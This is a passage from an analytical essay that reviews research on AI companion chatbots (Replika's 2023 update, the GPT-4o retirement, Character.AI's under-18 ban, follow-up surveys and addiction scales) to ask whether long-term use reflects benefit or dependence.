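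The sums are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. People may name too high a figure when refusing has no consequences, or too low a figure because, as the diary study suggests, they don't realise how much longer their work will take. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, used real money. After each of four conversations, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to that model. If their bid for a randomly selected model covered the cost of providing it, they got access at cost. Participants did best to bid what the subscription was worth to them, since a lower bid could lose them a subscription they wanted and a higher one could make them overpay. But these bids measure what newcomers would pay to get a chatbot, whereas the question for long-term users is how much they would need to be paid to give one up.

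People can also demand more money to give up a product because others use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found that American college students who used social media were willing to pay to have platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. A student can want to keep Instagram while everyone else has it and still prefer that nobody had it. The amount she would demand to quit by herself would then reflect her wish not to be left out.

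Similarly, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with real stakes that social forces raised what parents would pay for their teenagers' access to AI tools for schoolwork by more than 60%. Information about possible harm made parents more likely to support a ban in schools but no less willing to buy access for their own child. Fear of falling behind could explain much of the payment people would demand to give up an assistant that everyone in their office uses, but it probably explains little for a companion app, which is more private.

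The ChatGPT trial paid $40 a week, or about $173 a month. The valuations from Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that between a fifth and a quarter of AI users would turn that down, and daily users would presumably refuse more often. The trial therefore left out many of the people who value AI most, along with any who felt unable to stop.

### The experiment nobody has run on companions

No published experiment appears to have paid chatbot users for each hour they cut back, let them set binding limits on their own use, or randomly assigned long-term users of companion apps to stop. So there is no estimate of how much chatbot use comes from habit, how much comes from temptation, or how far users foresee either.

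The smartphone results can't fill the gap, since a feed of short videos and a companion with two years of shared history may tempt people in different ways. Researchers could adapt the method, but if they limited one companion app, they would have to check whether people simply opened another. In the smartphone experiment, when limits reduced time on the six main apps, about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. The bonus caused no detectable shift of that kind.

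Low demand for limits would also be hard to interpret. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) offered players of an online game tools for limiting their own play, and about 25% used them. Uptake was much higher in the smartphone experiment, probably in part because its surveys walked people through choosing their limits. If a companion company hid such a tool in a settings menu, few users might use it, but that would be little evidence that they were happy with their use of the chatbot.

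Taking a companion away from attached users also raises an ethical problem. An article on mental health apps, *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, warns that people who lose a source of support and connection may grieve for it, and that in rare cases, such as delusional attachment, the risk could be more serious. An ethics board could reasonably hesitate to approve a month without a companion for someone who has confided in it every night for three years. Excluding such people would make the trial safer but leave out the users researchers most need to study. A bonus for using less or a self-set limit is easier to justify because users keep the companion and decide how much to cut back.

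## What happens when a company changes or withdraws a companion

Companies change and close companion products for legal, commercial and technical reasons, without the ethics board approval that researchers would need to take a companion away. Long-term users then lose something they had not planned to give up. Such an event can serve as an unplanned experiment if the users did not choose the timing, similar people kept their access for comparison, and somebody measured how both groups were doing before and after the change.

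People who quit by choice are poor evidence of how quitting affects wellbeing. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that many teenagers left Character.AI, an app with millions of user-made characters, once they had new people in their lives. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. If that teenager was happier afterwards, the cause may have been the new relationship rather than leaving the app.

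### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with paying subscribers now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

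*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used automatic classifiers to analyze 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and the share classified as negative rose by about 11 percentage points. The negative share fell by about 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season doesn't explain the rise. It also fell by about 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023, so users don't complain about every update.

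Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, which means many people were also angry as customers. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled sad. They found explicit sadness in 65 and a link to the total loss of the companion in 40.

This is good evidence that the change caused the reaction. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the comparisons are with other periods instead of with people who kept the feature, and nobody had surveyed the users in January. Negative posts stayed unusually common almost every day until the end of February, but the data stop there, so they can't show whether the distress was fading before the feature came back.

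### Whether it is still the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They asked 320 companion app users to imagine a randomly assigned update and rate how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 |
| Companion unchanged, with an option to go back | 16 |
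| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |

In a similar experiment, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion got better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to love hundreds of other users at the same time. People therefore seem to react to how an update changes the relationship, even when the product improves. Participants only imagined these losses, though, and may have misjudged how they would feel.

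### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers within days. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend of the heart and reported crying all morning.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study by De Freitas's team that covers both this change and Replika's. The team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. The increase for Replika is more than twice that in the team's earlier paper, so the measured increase evidently depends a good deal on how researchers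 classify posts and which weeks they include.

GPT-4o was also a work tool, and many people missed it as one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of a relationship in 402 of them, or 27%. Other posts complained about disrupted work or losing the choice of model. Users also called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that empathy had not changed. If that is right, people missed a familiar character more than empathy.

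GPT-4o's return was temporary. From late September, ChatGPT could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even if the user had picked GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that free users couldn't select it and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5, according to 量子位's Chinese news article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

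The objection is fair, but even if only one user in twenty was paying, no more than about 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day. Most people who had used it while it was the default evidently didn't need that particular model. We can learn little from the figure about the minority who did, such as Lonnie DiNello, who cried with relief when the model came back.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the campaign's hashtag from between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, then gradually declined. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. People who had settled on another model had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag for saving the old one, so the low share doesn't show that few people found an alternative. The decline is also ambiguous, because people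 may have recovered, moved on or given up hope.

Those posts came from only 6,270 accounts. If OpenAI's 0.1% refers to the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, and the accounts in Wu's collection would be less than 1% of that number. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, equal to about 3% of that number. The posts show how bad the loss can be, but people who post about a loss probably feel it more than those who don't, so we can't infer the typical reaction from them.

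### Nineteen disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having a proper comparison group. The study lists 30 occasions when a company changed or withdrew a companion, and analyses the 19 that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. For each one, it follows the product's communities from 90 days before to 14 days after. It compares them with communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for whatever else was happening at the time.

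After an average disruption, the odds of a post or comment expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, though the last estimate is uncertain. These are small changes. If 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The rise in suicidal expression was much larger when the company removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

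The study also roughly estimates how fast distress fades. The jump in stress shrank by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, stress would return to its earlier trend in about 15 days, one day after the data end. The extra loneliness among users who got no help would disappear in about 10 days. The stress estimate is particularly uncertain because the data are also compatible with no fading.

The overall mood of a community's posts can change even if no member's mood does. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 members are always gloomy, and everyone posts once every ten days. Ten of the 100 daily posts are then gloomy. If an update makes the gloomy members post five times as often, they write 50 of 140 daily posts, and the gloomy share rises from 10% to 36%. The share falls again when they post less, even if they feel no better. Do and colleagues accordingly describe their results as changes in what communities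 express, and make no claim about individuals' mental health.

### Character.AI and its users under 18

In October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, a decision that Do and colleagues link to pressure from regulators and the legal system after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. The company first limited under-18s to two hours a day, and the full ban took effect on 25 November.

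No published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access, so we don't know how many moved to another app, spent more time with friends or felt better afterwards. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that seemed to come from teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent grief or distress. But they had to infer ages from the text, and they didn't compare the same teenagers before and after the ban.

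This is a missed opportunity, because an age limit creates a natural comparison group. Users who had turned 18 just before the ban kept their access, and users a few months younger lost it, though the two groups were otherwise much alike. If researchers had surveyed both groups in September and again in January, they could have estimated

effect of losing access = difference in change in wellbeing / difference in share who lost access

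Suppose the younger group's wellbeing had improved by 0.03 standard deviations more than the older group's, and 60% of the younger group had really lost access. The effect on those who lost it would be 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05 standard deviations. The method can measure effects only over the first few months, because the younger group regains access at 18. It also wouldn't show how the ban affected 14-year-olds.

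### Grief and withdrawal

Whether retention indicates wellbeing or dependence, we should expect users to be distressed just after losing a companion, since people mourn a good friend who moves away and smokers suffer when they stop. Even severe distress doesn't favour dependence. In the earlier example, User A, who benefited from his companion, loses far more in the first month without it than User B, who was harmed by hers. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, too, warmer chatbots increased people's sadness at parting without measurably affecting their health.

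What happens later is more informative.

| | If the companion was helping | If the user was dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Fades as she adjusts to the loss | Fades as the craving does |
| Replacement | She looks for something that helps as much | She switches to another product, or finds that she no longer wants one |
| Looking back | She would take the companion back | She is glad it has gone |
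| Wellbeing | Settles below its earlier level | Ends above its earlier level |

Recovery speed is the least useful sign for telling dependence from grief. Cravings can pass quickly while grief lasts for months, but a person can get over a minor friendship in a week, and a neglected social life takes a long time to rebuild. Hope that the company will reverse its decision makes recovery speed even harder to interpret. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people's responses depend partly on how final they think the ending is. Replika's owner and OpenAI both backed down after protests, so users had good reason to keep protesting.

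Many people try to replace a companion they have lost. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed with about a week's notice. Users often described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions on the Chinese platform RedNote after new national rules led several companies to restrict or retire companions in 2026. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them, while others stopped investing in them. Users couldn't always recover the companion they knew from saved conversations.

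Users' insistence on one particular companion looks more like grief than a craving for conversation, which any equally good chatbot should satisfy. It could still reflect dependence, since people can depend on a particular person who is bad for them. Finding a replacement is consistent with both wellbeing and dependence, because people replace a broken hearing aid and smokers switch brands when theirs disappears. It is more informative when a user could easily find a new companion but doesn't, and feels no worse.

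New attachments may also form quickly. In November 2026, nine months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users were mourning one of its successors. If some of these users had also mourned GPT-4o, that loss was less permanent than it felt, but nobody has checked whether any did.

After a company changes or withdraws a companion, offering users the original back is a better test than asking whether they are glad it changed or went away, because those who say yes may simply have made peace with something they couldn't change. Replika's owner made such an offer in March 2023 and must know how many long-standing users accepted, though no figure seems to be public.

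Wellbeing is the most direct measure if researchers wait long enough. User A never regains his earlier level, while User B passes hers after three months. Both would be worse off at 14 or 30 days, so studies that stop then could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues did find less loneliness within two weeks, but the people in their trial had mostly given up a work tool.

Comparing a user's wellbeing with an earlier level can also mislead. Someone who took up a companion after a bereavement would probably have improved anyway, so if she feels better six months after losing it, the companion wasn't necessarily holding her back. Researchers would have to compare her with a similarly bereaved user who still has a companion.

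## Follow-up studies and surveys of people who keep using companions

Surveying the same users twice comes closer to a fair comparison than counting posts does. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and contacted them again after an average of 12 months. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 331 were still using it and 108 had stopped.

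The one-year retention rate in Zhang's study was 75%, compared with 6.1% for monthly subscriptions in RevenueCat's figures. Much of the gap probably exists because Zhang's team admitted only people who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters, which excluded anyone who quit in the first few weeks. Half of the participants had already used the app for over a year.

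### Who was still there after a year

The clearest predictor of continuing was a seven-question score for intensity of use. The questions cover how long people chat each day, how many characters they can talk to about private matters, whether chatting is part of their routine, whether they are proud of it and whether they would miss it. Higher scores were associated with higher odds of still using the chatbot (odds ratio 1.95). If that ratio is per standard deviation (SD), as it appears to be, someone one SD below the average had about a 61% chance of continuing, compared with about 86% for someone one SD above it.

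People who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than people who came for entertainment, practical help or curiosity (odds ratio 1.03). People who confided more weren't more likely to continue either (odds ratio 0.85, not clearly different from 1). This counts against the idea that long-run users are mostly lonely people who can't leave. But these comparisons hold intensity constant, and the intensity score includes being sorry to lose the chatbots, so they may miss some of the attachment that keeps companionship users coming back.

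The 331 people who stayed described their chatbots in more personal terms over time. The number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217, but the share who described a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%.

### Use and wellbeing in the same survey

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They then predicted each person's wellbeing at follow-up from three main things. Leaving out age, gender and other background factors, and with everything in standard deviations, the result for intensity was

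wellbeing at follow-up = 0.75 × wellbeing at the start − 0.03 × intensity at the start − 0.08 × intensity at follow-up

The −0.03 estimate is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The −0.08 estimate is just distinguishable from zero. It means someone who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively at follow-up scored roughly a tenth of a point lower on a seven-point scale than expected from their earlier answers. Confiding in the chatbot and using it for companionship showed similar small associations.

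The study concludes that heavy early use leads to lower wellbeing through sustained use. It estimates this effect at about −0.03 by multiplying the association between early and later intensity (0.42) by the association between later intensity and wellbeing (−0.08). But the second association comes from a single survey, so it can't show whether heavier use or lower wellbeing came first. If a user's partner leaves her in the tenth month, by the twelfth she may feel worse, see fewer people and talk to her chatbot more, even if the chatbot is helping her.

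Only the use measured at the start clearly came before wellbeing at follow-up. The team also tested weighted combinations of early and late use as estimates of use in the months between the surveys. The more weight early use received, the weaker the association with wellbeing. Unhappiness that makes people chat more would produce this pattern, but so would a harmful effect of chatting that fades quickly.

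### How much in-person contact explains

The study's abstract attributes the lower wellbeing mainly to less time with other people. Its own coefficients give in-person contact a smaller role.

| Association (in SD) | All 439 | The 331 who kept using |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity with in-person time | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| In-person time with wellbeing | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Intensity with wellbeing, through in-person time | −0.02 | −0.02 |
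| Intensity with wellbeing, remaining | −0.06 | −0.11 |

In-person time accounts for a little under 30% of the association in the whole group, and about a sixth among people who kept using the chatbot. Accounting for it in the whole group only reduces the association from −0.08 to −0.06, so most of the association remains. The remaining −0.06 is no longer statistically significant, which may be why Zhang and colleagues treat the association as mostly explained.

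In-person time could explain a larger share than the study found, because the study measured it with one question about the previous week, and rough measurement tends to make the share look smaller. All three measurements also came from the same survey, so low wellbeing could have led people to see less of their friends. The ChatGPT deactivation trial is better evidence that chatbots displace human contact because it assigned the break at random, although its participants mostly used ChatGPT for work.

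### The people who dropped out and the people who quit

The follow-up lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the Prolific panel and the team could no longer reach them. Of the roughly 480 people it could still reach, about 92% took part. This means few people can have refused because of how they felt about the chatbot.

People who left Prolific still differed from those who stayed. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return, which makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, and belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82. Survivor selection, rather than a year of using Character.AI, could account for much of the fall, because the earlier averages cover all 1,182 people and the later ones only 439, with many of the happiest missing.

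To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used James Heckman's method of estimating how likely each person was to return and adjusting the results accordingly. One of the strongest predictors of returning was how many Prolific tasks someone had completed before. The adjustment works best if that number affects whether people return but is unrelated to their wellbeing or chatbot use. That is doubtful, because someone who fills in hundreds of surveys may also spend more time alone at a computer.

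The study doesn't compare the 331 people who continued with the 108 who stopped, which would be the most useful comparison for the question of retention. Instead, it gives the leavers a score of zero for use and includes them with everyone else. When the team left them out as a check, the negative association between intensity of use and wellbeing strengthened from −0.08 to −0.12. If the leavers had been flourishing, leaving them out should have weakened it. This hints that quitting did not make people much happier, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show more than that.

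Comparing the 108 people who quit with those who kept using companions would require no new data. By a rough calculation, groups of this size could reveal a difference of about 0.2 SD after adjusting for earlier wellbeing. Such a difference would not prove that quitting caused it, since some people quit because they have met someone. The study describes the 108 both as having stopped using Character.AI and as having stopped using chatbots, so some may have moved to another companion rather than quit.

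### Heavy use, companionship and confiding

An earlier survey by the same team, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found that heavier users were happier. The team questioned 1,131 Character.AI users once, and 237 of them also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The survey's entry rules and mix of new and long-standing users are almost identical to those of the follow-up study, so the two samples probably overlap heavily.

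In this survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use rated their wellbeing about 0.27 points higher on the seven-point scale. Those who used the chatbot mainly for companionship rated theirs 0.48 points lower than others who used it as intensively. Companionship was the main reason for 11.8% of users, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and this larger group also reported lower wellbeing.

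The same intensity score goes with higher wellbeing in the survey and slightly lower wellbeing in the follow-up. Both findings can be right. The survey compares different people, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about many things, including their chatbots. Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise both their intensity and wellbeing scores. The follow-up accounts for how happy each person was at the start, which removes much of this difference.

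Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between companionship users and everyone else was wider among intensive users and among people who confided more. The next table, calculated from their coefficients, shows points of wellbeing above or below an average user who came for other reasons. "Low" and "high" mean one SD below and above the average.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity, came for other reasons | −0.30 | +0.30 |
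| Intensity, came for companionship | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Confiding, came for other reasons | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Confiding, came for companionship | +0.02 | −0.58 |

Intensive companionship users were no worse off than light ones. The gap between them and other people widened with intensity because the others did better as their use intensified. Happiness did differ with confiding: companionship users who confided little were about as happy as other people, while those who confided a lot were more than half a point less happy. Neither pattern appeared clearly when the team identified companionship users by their descriptions instead, and the companionship group in the table has only about 130 people.

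The shared chats suggest one reason people who confided more were less happy. Among the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts very likely had them before opening the app. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than a single survey can support, because the survey did not observe anyone's loneliness getting worse.

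People with few friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, but the wellbeing gap between them and better-connected people was no smaller among companionship users. This is troubling because the gap should have been smaller if companions made up for missing friends. However, the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest benefit or a modest harm for isolated people.

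The survey also found almost no relationship between tenure and wellbeing (0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.08), and the follow-up didn't find one either. People who had used Character.AI for over a year were, on average, about as happy as newer users with the same intensity of use. We can therefore infer very little about someone's wellbeing from long use alone. Long use could still have an effect, because if unhappy people were more likely to stay and the chatbot made them happier, the two tendencies could cancel out. The same could happen if happy people were more likely to stay and the chatbot made them less happy.

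### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, dealt better with timing by surveying people four times over a year. This let them check whether loneliness predicted chatbot use four months later, and whether use predicted later loneliness.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four surveys of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot socially. Social use included asking for advice about life decisions, so many of them were probably using an assistant such as ChatGPT.

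The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness.

| Measure | Loneliness predicts later chatbot use | Chatbot use predicts later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| Broader scale of social connection | Yes | No clear effect |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's general sense of connection is too stable to shift much in a few months, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. If so, the single question detected a real effect that the broader scale missed.

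But a single question is also a noisy measure, and noise can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every night because she is very isolated. In March she happens to give a middling answer about her isolation, and in July she gives a more accurate one. Her chatbot use in March then appears to predict a rise in isolation that never happened. A broader scale contains less of this noise, which could be why the effect disappeared. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

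If both links are real, they form a loop in which a lonely person uses the chatbot, becomes a little lonelier, and so uses it more. A strong loop should increase use over time, especially among lonely people. But Hedrih reports that average social use did not change significantly over the year, so any loop was weak, affected only some people, or was offset by other people cutting back.

Dunn's group has also found that chatbots can help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They resemble the shy man in the earlier example, who may have less reason to return to the app once he can talk to his sister.

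### Closeness to a chatbot and loneliness in the rest of life

The profile study *Self-Expansion Through AI* reanalyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI for social purposes. They had created the companion they described 19 months earlier on average, and they spent about five and a half hours a week with AI. Three-quarters of the companions ran on general-purpose products such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

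The study measured how useful people found the AI, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune with it they felt, whether they thought it could have feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves. Latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar combinations of answers, produced five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a tool to people with an intimate bond. Usefulness and closeness tended to rise together, so the groups are more like points on a single scale than five distinct types.

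People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but their loneliness differed only weakly from that of other groups. These results don't establish that companions meet an immediate need without making people less lonely. The study grouped people by how close they were to an AI, which partly explains why the closer groups reported feeling more connected to it. The weak difference in loneliness is also ambiguous, because the groups would look similar today if the closest users had started out much lonelier and their companions had removed most of that extra loneliness.

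*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey from November 2026 of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most countries, these users were more likely to rate the companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% of Polish users.

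These lukewarm responses don't suggest that most young users feel AI companions have changed their lives or that they can't stop using them. But the responses come from anyone who had used AI as a companion, and the published results don't separate people who tried it for a week from people who have used it for years. Companion users also reported more loneliness, and Gallup says it can't determine why from its findings.

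Another result from the survey is a reason to be cautious about people's own ratings of what helps. Young people who scrolled through short videos when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often. Scrolling may well help for an evening. Similarly, a user who says her companion helps could be right about the short term but unable to tell how it has affected her over a year.

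### People who say they are addicted

The strongest accounts of harm come from people who describe themselves as addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. It describes three types of addiction: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion and endless questions. It links all three to the "AI genie" phenomenon, the idea that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

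The three types of use could look the same in a log, but different things helped people stop. For example, finding a substitute activity seemed to help people in the role-play group more. Leaving can also be unpleasant for reasons other than craving. The study quotes a Character.AI message warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

These posts are good evidence that some people want to stop and struggle to do so. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", which made contented users unlikely to appear. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the features that people blamed for their addiction are any less common among contented users.

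*Frictionless Love* extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions from posts in seven communities about companions and used the text to infer signs of addiction. It sorted the chatbots by role, such as romantic partner, soulmate, coach or guardian. Posts about romantic partner chatbots often mentioned using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

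The high figure for coaches is surprising if one expects romance to be the main danger. People may turn to a coach when their work or studies are already going badly, and then mention those problems in the same post. The researchers also found slightly more reported benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852). These counts reflect what people choose to post about, so they don't measure whether companions do more good than harm.

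The sample also favours dramatic stories. For the largest community, which is about Character.AI, the team used only posts that had received at least moderate approval from other members. An account of a painful break-up with a chatbot is more likely to get that approval than a remark about an uneventful 20-minute chat. The seven communities have about 3 million members, so even 3,000 members writing that they could not quit would be one in a thousand, but many others who can't quit presumably never post about it.

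### What clinical criteria count

Both Reddit studies compare what people wrote with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. Each component can indicate a serious problem, but most also have a harmless version.

| Component | Meaning | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Thinking all day about a new partner |
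| Mood modification | She uses it to change how she feels | Phoning a friend after a bad day |
| Tolerance | She needs more of it for the same effect | Spending longer on something she enjoys more and more |
| Withdrawal | She feels bad without it | Missing a husband who is away |
| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of her life | Arguing with a relative who disapproves of it |
| Relapse | She tries to cut down but can't | Giving up a hobby out of embarrassment, then returning gladly |

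Mood modification is the clearest example of the difficulty. The main evidence of benefit from the one-session experiments was that companions relieved loneliness, but on this list, using a companion to relieve loneliness counts towards addiction. Tolerance is nearly as hard to interpret. A person may spend more hours with a companion because she gets more out of each hour or because she gets less, as in Stigler and Becker's account of music and heroin. *Frictionless Love* renames tolerance "attachment to chatbot" and treats it as escalating use, so a user who simply grows fonder of her companion can show this sign of addiction.

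Lonnie DiNello, the graduate student with the imaginary whaling village, would meet at least the salience, mood modification and withdrawal criteria on an addiction checklist for the same year in which she recovered from severe depression. Deleting her Tinder account could count as conflict, but the checklist can't show whether that was a loss or a sensible decision.

The intensity score in the Character.AI studies measures whether chatbots are part of people's daily routine and whether people feel out of touch without them. An addiction questionnaire might include similar questions to measure salience and withdrawal. Yet in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with higher scores were happier, so a clinician who treated a high score as a symptom would have picked out many people who were doing well.

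A diagnosis of chatbot addiction might use criteria like the official ones for gaming. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* explains that the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires five within a year. Suppose a companion user thinks about her chatbot a lot (preoccupation), misses it when she is offline (withdrawal), talks to it for longer than she used to (tolerance), uses it to escape a bad mood (escapism) and lies about it because people laugh at her (deception). She would meet the threshold of an adapted version without having lost control or damaged any other part of her life.

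The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has stricter core criteria for gaming disorder. The criteria are impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, usually over 12 months. They are closer to dependence in the sense of continued use beyond what a person would choose. The user in the last paragraph would not meet them, but someone who had failed an exam, repeatedly tried to cut down and still chatted until four every morning might.

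### Scales that turn enthusiasm into a score

Researchers usually measure dependence by adding up answers to a questionnaire, and their choice of questions and cut-off can determine how many "addicts" they find. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets its thresholds by rank, counting anyone in the top quarter as high. The same share would have counted as high if everyone in the sample had used AI half as much, so a reader could mistake "25% scored high on an AI addiction scale" for a finding about researchers. The scale's developers say that a high score doesn't mean clinical addiction, and they intend the scale as a prompt for reflection.

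Another problem arises when a scale combines loss of control with attachment. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* studies AI companion users with a measure that includes loss of control, distress without the chatbot and relapse, but also one-sided intimacy and how important the relationship feels. Suppose such a scale had five questions about loss of control and five about attachment, each scored from 1 to 5. A woman who loves her companion but can stop whenever she likes could average 3, with all 1s on control and all 5s on attachment. A man who feels nothing for his chatbot but can't stop using it could get the same average from the opposite answers.

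According to the study, its measure does not diagnose dependence or estimate how common it is. This matters especially for long-term users, because people who have had a companion for three years are likely to feel attached to it. A scale that combines attachment with difficulty stopping would tend to rate them as more dependent than newcomers, even if they had no more trouble stopping.

Reviews find little agreement about what researchers are measuring. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of problematic AI use, reports that some studies treat it as a behavioural addiction, others treat it as reliance on a tool for everyday tasks, and others borrow criteria from gaming or social media. No official diagnosis exists for addiction to social chatbots. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews possible causes, such as emotional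 attachment and instant rewards, but describes the data as preliminary and doesn't propose a formal disorder.

Some critics even question whether chatbot addiction is a useful idea, because few studies show that users suffer serious consequences or can no longer function. The researchers who proposed the three types reply that refusing to recognise a real problem also harms people. The evidence so far does not establish a separate disorder, and a borrowed checklist can't supply the missing evidence. But a person can use a companion more than she would choose to, and be worse off for it, without having a disorder.

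## Which measurements would separate benefit from dependence

It is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether someone uses a companion more than she would choose to. Researchers can tell from her decisions if they offer her the right choices and then follow how she fares. The models in the earlier sections give five explanations for why a person might still be using a companion after several years, and each makes predictions about seven things researchers could measure.

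### Five explanations and what they predict

| | Future loss of access announced | Use after a temporary cut | Self-set limits | Forecast of own use | Liking and wanting | Wellbeing months after removal | Offered it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial habit | Cuts back early | Stays lower for a while | Declines | Accurate | Rise together | Lower | Accepts |
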